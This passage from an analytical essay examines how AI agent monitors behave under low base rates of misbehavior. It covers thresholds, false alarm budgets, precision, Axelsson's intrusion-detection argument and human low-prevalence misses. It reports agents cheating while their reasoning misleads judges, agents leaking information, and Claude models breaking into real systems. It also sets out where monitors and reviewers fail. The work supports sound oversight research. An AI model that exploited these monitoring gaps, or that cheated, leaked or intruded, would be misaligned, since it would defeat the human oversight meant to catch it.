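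Showing the monitor more of the transcript does not always reduce the overlap. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares monitoring strategies across five models and finds that the agent's reasoning sometimes misled judges on tasks where the agent had cheated. The strategy that did best on average showed the judge only the arguments of two debaters, without the transcript.

### What a false alarm costs

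How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the monitor flags something. In auto mode, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic expects a false alarm to cause a single retry. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions that reach the classifier has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal, if the errors are independent. The fast first stage on its own would refuse eight or nine of those 100 actions. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, so with that stage alone, false alarms would often stop long sessions.

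The slower second stage that Anthropic added cut false alarms by 8.1 percentage points but increased misses by 10.4 points. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the trade is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. That assumption seems reasonable for an unwanted branch deletion but less so for a leaked customer database. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve a separate category of actions, which includes sending secrets to outside services.

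Halting an agent is more disruptive than refusing one action. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that detects when an agent recruited to leak information gives in. A threshold strict enough for halting agents flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. It caught 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak, far fewer than a looser threshold meant for sending single calls to review.

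A monitor can also have a low false alarm rate because it flags very little. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners that look for malicious instructions in the "skill" files that people add to coding agents. One scanner, set to flag only files in the most severe category, wrongly flagged just 0.73% of benign files but found only 18% of malicious ones.

### How people set thresholds

Recent research usually sets the threshold using a false alarm budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines this as choosing the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false alarm rate within a limit. The base rate doesn't affect this choice. The paper also gives an alternative, in which the developer assigns a value to each catch and a penalty to each false alarm, then picks the threshold with the best total. This method can reproduce the predator's rule if the developer weights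 the values and penalties by how often each kind of transcript occurs. The experiments use the budget because nobody had measured how large the penalties should be.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, goes further and fits thresholds to clean data only, so the number of attacks in the data cannot affect them. The budget applies to the combined score of seven detectors because detectors that each flagged 10% of clean cases would together send 47% of them to review.

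The number of people available to read flagged transcripts usually sets the budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point and cites a protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues in which reviewers could examine only 2% of agent runs. Some monitors cannot meet a small budget. Suppose a prompted monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of benign ones. Even the strictest threshold, which flags only 10s, will flag 3% of benign transcripts, so the monitor cannot meet a 1% budget.

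Fixing the share of transcripts that can be flagged for review protects a monitor from the predator's weakness, but fixing the number does so only while traffic stays constant. Suppose reviewers can read 500 flagged transcripts a day out of a million. With d' = 2, the threshold has to be so strict that the monitor misses about 90% of misbehavior. If traffic grows to ten million transcripts a day and the company hires no more reviewers, the miss rate rises to about 97%, even if the base rate stays the same. The extra benign transcripts would cause more false alarms than the reviewers could read, so the threshold has to be stricter.

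OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity across tens of millions of agent runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. A monitor with d' = 2 and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would miss about 96% of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor is probably better than that, since it flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, though employees can report only what they notice.

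Companies also change thresholds after launch, often because of complaints. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked many legitimate biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic had expected this and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic, as the rule recommends when a miss would be very harmful. That month, after criticism of other restrictions on the model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August. These classifiers check what users ask for, not what agents do, and some of the reduction may come from a narrower list of forbidden topics or a better classifier.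 Still, the episode shows how a threshold can move after launch because people complain about false alarms but often don't notice misses.

However, complaints do not necessarily tie the threshold to the base rate. Nearly all transcripts are benign whether misbehavior makes up 1% of them or 0.01%, so the number of false alarms, and presumably of complaints, is almost the same. The monitor would share the predator's weakness if the people in charge judged it by the share of alerts that turn out to be real. That share falls as misbehavior gets rarer, and raising the threshold brings it back up. If a company raised its threshold until half of its alerts were real, then with d' = 2 it would miss about 82% of misbehavior at a base rate of 1% and over 99.9% at 0.01%.

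### Whether language models adjust to a base rate

A bird learns how common mimics are by eating some of them, but most monitors judge each transcript separately, with no record of earlier ones. The base rate of misbehavior can therefore affect them only through the threshold, the training data or the prompt. The prompt matters most for a monitor that only answers yes or no. No published study appears to have varied the actual or stated base rate for an agent monitor and then measured how much misbehavior it misses. The available evidence comes from language models that judge other things.

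In the closest test, *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. (A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant.) The prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so there was little room for change. The models' d' changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, which is roughly what detection theory predicts when only the threshold moves.

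The size of the shift was often wrong. Raising the share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% increases the odds that a given text is AI-written 16-fold, so an ideal judge would multiply its own odds by 16 for every text. On a logarithmic scale, the base models made between 6% and 51% of that adjustment. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with adjustments between 1.3 and 3.9 times the ideal. For one of those models, naming the share of human texts first roughly halved the shift.

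If a prompted monitor behaved like those five, telling it that misbehavior is very rare would make it miss more misbehavior than it would by following the predator's rule. But Laubrock tested small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on a task they did badly, sometimes worse than chance. None of the stated shares was close to 1 in 10,000. Stated odds have had little effect on other models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), base models mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, regardless of the bias stated in the prompt, and post-trained models did only slightly better.

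Examples in the prompt can also suggest a base rate. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that models reading medical images diagnosed cancer or a collapsed lung more often when more of their examples were positive, and the relationship was nearly linear. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found a lopsided effect in a small model that judged answers to questions about videos. When three of its four examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, while human annotators accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. When three of the four were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate.

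Ahmad and colleagues think this happened because the judge already leaned toward answering yes. The direction of the lean matters for monitors because yes usually means that the agent misbehaved. If a monitor also leaned toward yes, a prompt full of benign examples might have little effect, while one full of failures might cause many false alarms. The result is fragile, since only one set of examples was skewed toward acceptance and it contained a different mix of questions from the others.

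Past cases may sway newer models less. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models that decided requests under written policies after seeing similar past cases. Four of the models shifted their decisions toward the outcomes recorded for those cases. In the main experiments the shift was about 39 percentage points, and a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced it to about 22. The tests detected no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, although opposite shifts on different requests could have canceled out.

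Context also matters less when the model already strongly favors one verdict. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most safety judges kept most of their verdicts regardless of the extra information they received. They changed their verdicts more often on topics that are uncommon in a large collection of web text. If the same is true of agent monitors, a stated base rate would most affect verdicts on unfamiliar behavior, where a stricter threshold could do the most damage.

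Anthropic's study of auto mode provides one piece of direct evidence about an agent monitor. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked fewer of these commands as sessions went on, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A long run of harmless requests therefore did not make the classifier noticeably more lenient. However, the study used blatant commands, and a change in the classifier's threshold would show up first on borderline cases.

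A monitor's threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to the base rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that showing a language model a written record of the steps behind a recommendation changes how readily the model rejects it. A monitor whose error rates were measured on short transcripts may therefore apply a different threshold to long ones.

### Uncommon kinds under the same rule

So far p has been the share of transcripts with any misbehavior at all. The rule has a further consequence when misbehavior comes in several kinds. With two kinds, a monitor that minimizes its expected costs should flag a transcript when

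p_1 × f_1(x) × C_1 + p_2 × f_2(x) × C_2 > p_benign × f_benign(x) × C_false

Each kind counts in proportion to its frequency, p_1 or p_2, so signs of an uncommon kind must be much stronger than signs of a common one to trigger a flag.

A guard model can learn these proportions from its training data, even without being given a base rate. Suppose half of the training transcripts contain misbehavior, with one disabled log for every 49 careless deletions. Suppose also that each kind has its own signs, which separate it from benign work with d' = 2, and that all errors count equally. A monitor that learned the best rule for this mixture would miss about 16% of the deletions and about two thirds of the disabled logs, yet its overall recall would be 83%. If the two kinds were equally common in the training data, it would miss about a fifth of each.

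This version of the predator's weakness can arise even when misbehavior is common overall. A fixed false alarm budget does not remove it, because the monitor's scores already reflect how common each kind of misbehavior was in the training data. Developers can counteract it by giving the uncommon kind more weight during training, if they have examples of it.

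## How low base rates fill a monitor's alerts with false alarms

A monitor with a fixed threshold catches the same share of misbehavior however rare misbehavior is. But as the base rate falls, benign transcripts make up more of what it checks, so a larger share of its alerts are false alarms. The people who read those alerts may then react in ways that let misbehavior through.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

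Bayes' theorem gives a monitor's precision from the base rate p, the recall R and the false alarm rate F. Of all transcripts, a share p × R are misbehaving ones that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − p) × F are benign ones that it also flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The same formula is easier to use as odds:

odds that an alert is real = (p / (1 − p)) × (R / F)

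Suppose the monitor in the running example has a false alarm rate of 1% and an overall recall of 82%. An alert multiplies the odds that a transcript contains misbehavior by 82, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. Each day, the monitor flags 82 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts and about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 0.8%, meaning that about one alert in 123 is a real case.

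| Base rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 0.08% |

The transcripts that the monitor passes look much more reassuring. Only 18 of about 990,000 contain misbehavior, or one in 55,000. This is mostly due to the low base rate, since a monitor that never flagged anything would still be right about 9,999 transcripts in 10,000. Because misses are so rare, a company checking passed transcripts at random would have to read about 55,000 to find one.

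Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain so much misbehavior. In the part of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that covers hijacked agents, two thirds of the transcripts are harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 67%. The benchmark therefore reports recall at a false alarm rate below 10% instead of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Even that limit would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

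Another popular metric, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a random misbehaving transcript a higher score than a random benign one. It does not depend on the base rate, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that it averages over many thresholds that no working alarm would use.

### Axelsson's one in 100,000

Computer security ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson's example is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so about one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion.

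If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be, rather than its ability to recognize intrusions, and that this rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000.

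That number depends on guesses about the base rate and about how many false alarms a person can tolerate. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties, and Axelsson assumed that this person could cope if about half the alarms were false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version of the argument published in 2000, cited research on power stations, paper mills and large ships which suggested that even this was optimistic, since most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

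At other base rates, for half of all alerts to be real, the false alarm rate can be no higher than roughly p × R. In the running example, that limit is about 1 in 12,000. It is looser than Axelsson's figure because misbehavior in the example is five times as common as intrusion records at the imaginary site. The example's monitor has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, which is about 120 times too high.

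Axelsson acknowledges that the answer also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose each transcript in the running example contains 100 actions, and each misbehaving transcript contains one dangerous action. If a monitor judges each action separately, the base rate is one in a million, and a 1% false alarm rate produces a million false alarms a day. Published false alarm rates are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same unit.

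### Known attacks and anomalies

Axelsson divides detectors into anomaly detectors and signature detectors (the 1999 paper calls the latter "policy" detectors). A signature detector looks for patterns that somebody has already decided are bad. Fixed rules for agents are signature detectors, and guard models are close to them because they learn from known failures.

The base rate problem is worse for anomaly detectors than for signature detectors because people often do unusual but harmless things. A new employee, a new program or a late night before a deadline can all look strange. A narrow signature can produce almost no alerts on harmless activity, but according to the 1999 paper, broadening it to catch more variations also raises its false alarm rate.

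Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Every result counted as anomaly detection had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. Across signature and anomaly detectors, several systems exceeded the requirement by a factor of between ten and a thousand, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency, came close to the requirement.

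The evidence that the two families differ clearly is weak. All the anomaly results came from one study of two tools. Two other systems, which had learned the normal patterns in programs' calls to the operating system, came close to meeting the requirement, but Axelsson did not count them as anomaly detectors. The DARPA result may also make the signature detectors look better than they are. They caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them. Their false alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless background traffic in the test had not changed.

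Signature detectors therefore have trouble with novel attacks. Anomaly detectors might catch them but have trouble keeping false alarms down. A company faces the same choice over the 10 novel cases in the running example. If it adds an anomaly detector that catches all 10 and flags 1% of benign transcripts, only one in a thousand of that detector's alerts will be a novel failure.

### A test on failing agents

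Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built an anomaly detector for agents and calculated its precision at lower failure rates. The detector looks for silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the task, raises no error and gives a fluent answer. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, for example by transferring an airline customer to a human without changing the reservation, so they are milder than much of what monitors are meant to catch.

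The detector learns only from successful runs. It records the agent's activations at each step, measures how far each step of a new run lies from the average, and uses the largest distance as the run's score. The full version adds a similar distance for the text and a check for tool errors. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold to flag 10% of successful runs.

On 165 test runs, the detector caught 63% of failures with 98% precision, but 87% of those runs had failed. Bayes' theorem gives the precision at more realistic failure rates, if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

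| Share of runs that fail | Precision, flagging 10% of successful runs | Precision, flagging 5% of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (test set) | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
| 1% | 6% | 10% |

The stricter threshold lowers recall from 63% to 58%. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,600 alerts from the looser threshold would be a real failure.

These figures are rough because the test set contained only 21 successful runs, and 10% of them is about two. The figures are also probably a little too favorable to the detector, because it scored those runs against a reference that included them. When Naagarajan and Streif held each successful run out of the reference before scoring it, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.813.

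A prompted monitor, a language model with 24 billion parameters, did worse. It classified 99% of 660 transcripts as failures. An alert from such a monitor carries almost no information, because R / F is close to 1 and the precision is therefore close to the base rate. The model had no access to the database that determined whether a task had succeeded, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

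Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for human review, with a threshold based on how many alerts the reviewers can handle.

### From false alarms to misses

A monitor with low precision can still have high recall. In the running example, the monitor flags 82 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts, and the company would find all 82 if somebody read every alert carefully. It would find fewer only if people ran out of time, raised the threshold or stopped paying attention.

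In the simplest case, reviewers run out of time. The table shows how many of the day's 100 misbehaving transcripts they would find, assuming they recognize every real case they read. The last column also assumes that the monitor's scores for misbehaving and normal transcripts form two bell curves of equal width. With these error rates, the curves' means are about 3.2 standard deviations apart (a d' of about 3.2).

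| Alerts read per day | Found when reading in random order | Found when reading the highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 22 |
| 500 | 4 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 64 |
| All 10,081 | 82 | 82 |

If reviewers check 500 alerts a day in random order, they find 4% of the misbehavior, even though the monitor flags 82% of it. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first raises this to 47% with almost no extra work. The exact figures in the last column depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to fit, but ranking by any useful score should beat random order.

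Ranking alerts by score can keep reviewers from seeing uncommon kinds of misbehavior. A monitor trained mostly on careless deletions may score a disabled log just above the threshold, and reviewers who start at the top will never reach it. If they read 500 alerts in random order instead, each alert has about a 5% chance of being read. A company could therefore select most of the alerts it reviews by rank and a few at random from the rest.

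Reading only the top 500 alerts is the same as raising the threshold until 500 remain. A company that wanted half its alerts to be real would have to raise the threshold further, and the monitor's recall would fall from 82% to about 19%. A strict limit on false alarms can even stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agent failures during a run, had thresholds set to limit its false alarm rate to 10%. In 25 of 48 test configurations and repeats, it raised no alerts. It sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that alerting on that level alone would have exceeded the limit.

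People may also ignore alerts they have time to read. Axelsson expected this even at the imaginary site, which would produce few enough alarms for staff to investigate them all. He recalled old advice to burglars and saboteurs to tamper with an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to it going off for no reason.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code's permission requests shows how large the effect might be. These requests are like alerts from a monitor that flags nearly everything, with almost perfect recall and very low precision. Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

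The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The study also did not vary how many of the requests were dangerous, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of repetition. But ordinary users behave similarly, approving 97% of permission requests even though they reject 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

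False alarms can also cluster in one kind of work. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that a limit on the overall false alarm rate does not limit the rate for each group of tasks. If one team's legitimate work sets off most of the alerts, reviewers may learn to dismiss that team's alerts, including the real ones.

### Adding a second check

A second, more expensive check can examine only what the first one flags, much as some birds taste a suspicious mealworm before eating it. If the second check keeps a share R2 of the real alerts and F2 of the false ones, the odds that a remaining alert is real are

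(p / (1 − p)) × (R / F) × (R2 / F2)

In auto mode's published tests, the slower second stage kept about 89% of the dangerous actions the first stage had flagged and about 5% of its false alarms. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise the share of blocked actions that were dangerous from about one in 900 to about one in 50.

In the running example, a second check that performed as well as the first would leave 73 real alerts and about 470 false ones, a precision of 13%. Reviewers with time for 500 alerts would then find about 67 cases, compared with 47 by ranking alone. The second check would have to read only 1% of all transcripts.

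The second check could not catch the 18 cases that the first check had missed. Loosening the first check to flag 10% of benign transcripts would cut the number missed to two or three, under the bell-curve assumption. But the second check would then have to read ten times as many transcripts, and about ten times as many false alarms would get past it.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It chose a very loose first stage, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed only those transcripts, so it would not have seen an incident without such signs. The search found the same four incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

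A search can also miss incidents because of which transcripts it covers. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a batch that the search had left out. Anthropic found that batch while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

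Companies can also wait for more evidence about the same user or agent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a company should wait before acting on an intrusion alarm, given that most alarms are false. In simulations, a simplified version of its waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Auto mode uses a fixed number, handing over to the user after three refusals in a row.

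In the running example, a second independent alert about the same agent would raise the chance of misbehavior from 0.8% to about 40%. But real alerts are rarely independent, since a monitor that wrongly flags an agent's legitimate task once will probably flag it again. Waiting for a second alert is also a poor option when the agent's next action might delete a database.

Studying false alarms is another way to raise precision. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* revisits Axelsson's argument and recommends analyzing false alarms as deeply as real ones. A company that then filters out common types of false alarm, as Anthropic does, also has to test each new filter on known failures.

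### Alert volumes in 2026

Published figures suggest that very few flagged transcripts reach a person. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 a week, the same as in April, according to a summary of the company's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026). According to the same summary, the monitor that reads prompts as well as outputs checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. About half of the text in agents' transcripts passes through this monitor at some point, and it cannot flag anything in the other half, however high its recall on the text it reads.

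Some monitors appear to meet Axelsson's requirement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search those chats for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. That is about one flag per 100,000 chats, so even if every flag was wrong, the false alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. But we cannot tell from the number of flags how many harmful chats the search missed.

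Precision is hard for outsiders to estimate, even when a company publishes its mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 0.4% of the bans and 11% of the appeals. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than either figure, because some people with a good case never appeal and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

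## How human reviewers miss rare targets

People who search images for weapons or tumors miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The target is what a person is looking for, and its prevalence is the share of images that contain it, which corresponds to a monitor's base rate. The effect matters for monitoring because people make the final check on what monitors flag, and they may overlook misbehavior that a monitor has correctly flagged.

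Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers in an artificial baggage-screening task decided whether each image contained a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In older experiments on sustained attention, people could miss a rare target because it vanished while their minds wandered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in screening tasks the image stays until the person moves on.

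Under the predator's rule, the threshold should also be stricter when targets are rare. Cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% divides the odds of a target by 99, so the threshold should move by ln(99) / d' standard deviations, however serious each kind of error is. That is about 2.3 for a d' of 2 and 1.1 for a d' of 4. The volunteers' misses rose from 7% to 30%, which corresponds to a move of about 0.95 if d' stayed the same. Their answers therefore shifted in the direction of the rule, but probably not as far.

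### Radiologists and airport screeners

Professionals show the effect too. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. Because the cases were spread out, they raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

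| | Clinic (about 1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The practice missed 15 of the cancers in the clinic, though they could be seen. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

A stricter threshold does not seem to explain the whole difference. The error rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If a stricter threshold alone had cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. This estimate is rough because the drop in false alarms was not statistically significant. The setting also changed with the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real,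 but a working day differs from a study session in other ways.

Wolfe and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain some of the improvement in the fifth set, since it came last.

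### The size of the shift

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, usually 2% to 5%, with one of around 50%. At low prevalence, people's thresholds for reporting a target were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). This standard deviation mostly reflects the spread among participants, so it is not the unit used for d'. If thresholds follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets was stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. There was no reliable change in d'.

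The real shift may be somewhat smaller. Small studies found the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, although Caruso and colleagues think differences in the studies' methods are a more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Experts and novices did not differ reliably.

The shift toward answering "no" was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right than when they received no feedback. If targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens the habit of answering "no". In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, low prevalence made people more reluctant to report a target only if they received feedback. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may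 therefore exaggerate the effect in jobs where people seldom find out whether they were right.

Without feedback, the tendency to miss rare targets can reverse. When people sort items into categories one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they may start counting borderline items as part of it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, and it appears more in classification tasks than in searches.

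### Why searchers miss

A threshold calculated from yes-or-no answers does not show what went wrong during the search. A screener might look straight at a gun and take it for something harmless, give up before reaching it, or never notice that part of the image. Any of these produces a miss and could also reduce false alarms, because a person who examines fewer objects has fewer chances to mistake one for a weapon.

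Eye tracking helps separate these causes. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which 10% of images contained a target. In 76% of the misses, the person never looked at the target. In the rest, the person looked at it but did not report it, which is consistent with a stricter threshold. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) likewise report that people look at fewer objects and demand more evidence when targets are rare.

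Giving up early may not be the main reason people fail to look at rare targets, though it is the usual explanation and people do answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare. If it were the main reason, rarity should have a smaller effect when there is no separate image to give up on. Becker and colleagues tested this with 24 letters that either stayed still for six seconds at a time or drifted continuously across the screen for 24 minutes. People found 48% of targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%, and the gap was about the same for still and moving letters.

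In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one present in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. Half the displays contained a target, so overall rarity gave the searchers no reason to give up early. They still found a smaller share of the rarer letters (37%) than of the more common ones (41%). Becker and colleagues propose that people look closely at fewer of the rare targets because an object has to stand out more to attract attention when its kind is rare.

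The evidence for this is suggestive. The gaps were only about five percentage points, the researchers did not track anyone's eyes, and a person can stop searching a moving display without pressing a button. Slips of the finger are a less promising explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in one early experiment, but that other researchers could not replicate this.

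### Rare kinds of target

The two-letter experiment resembles monitoring in that misbehavior may be common overall while one kind of it is uncommon. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also seen few examples of the 30 items in the rarer group, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity.

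Frequent targets of one kind may not help people find rare targets of another. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### What reduces the effect, and at what price

The same 2007 paper describes tests of seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs. Peltier and Becker report that only one raised detection. Chen and Howe (2016) describe that remedy in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a threat, and received no feedback. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with threats, and gave feedback during the bursts. The miss rate at 2% prevalence then fell to the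 level normally found at 50%.

The bursts mostly loosened the threshold, since false alarms rose as well and d' stayed about the same. They also added 400 images to a workload of 1,000, and the benefit of a burst wears off after a few dozen images. Bursts worked better with professionals, also raising d' among airport screeners and specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra images through the task instead of grouping them. Students looked for a T among L-shaped letters in 250 displays, and 10% of the displays contained one. The researchers added 50 probe trials, which always contained a T and ended by showing the student where it was. The probes improved detection in the original 250 displays about as much as a burst did.

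False alarms did not rise and stayed below about 2%. But letters are so easy to tell apart once a person looks at them that even a much looser threshold might cause few false alarms. Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggested that probes worked instead by drawing people's eyes toward letters that resembled the probed target. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 18% to 12%, though people did not look at more letters overall or change how they judged the ones they looked at.

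The benefit of probes is narrow. When students searched for both T and O but the probes contained only one of those letters, they found more of that letter and no more of the other. The more often a letter appeared in probes, the more its detection improved. Becker and colleagues suggest that probes with a mix of guns, knives and bombs might make people more alert to weapons in general, but nobody had shown this when they wrote.

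Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was fake. Supervisors mainly use the results to train screeners and identify those who need more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not, and in which screeners found the work more engaging. But authorities keep the performance data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from threats appearing more often.

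In a simulation of breast screening, Chen and Howe found no clear benefit from adding "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. They compared this with the practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read every scan and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on catch trials, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. People found more targets with catch trials, but when the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumors, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. There was no convincing evidence of improvement in d', a measure of how well people distinguish images with targets from images without them.

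We can't infer much from this result about catch trials for somebody who works alone, because the comparison group already had a second reader. The experiments were also small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, and most participants were students. Still, Chen and Howe's explanation of the false alarms is plausible. People can lower their threshold for reporting a target without many extra false alarms if targets are easy to distinguish from everything else, but otherwise most of the extra catches bring extra false alarms.

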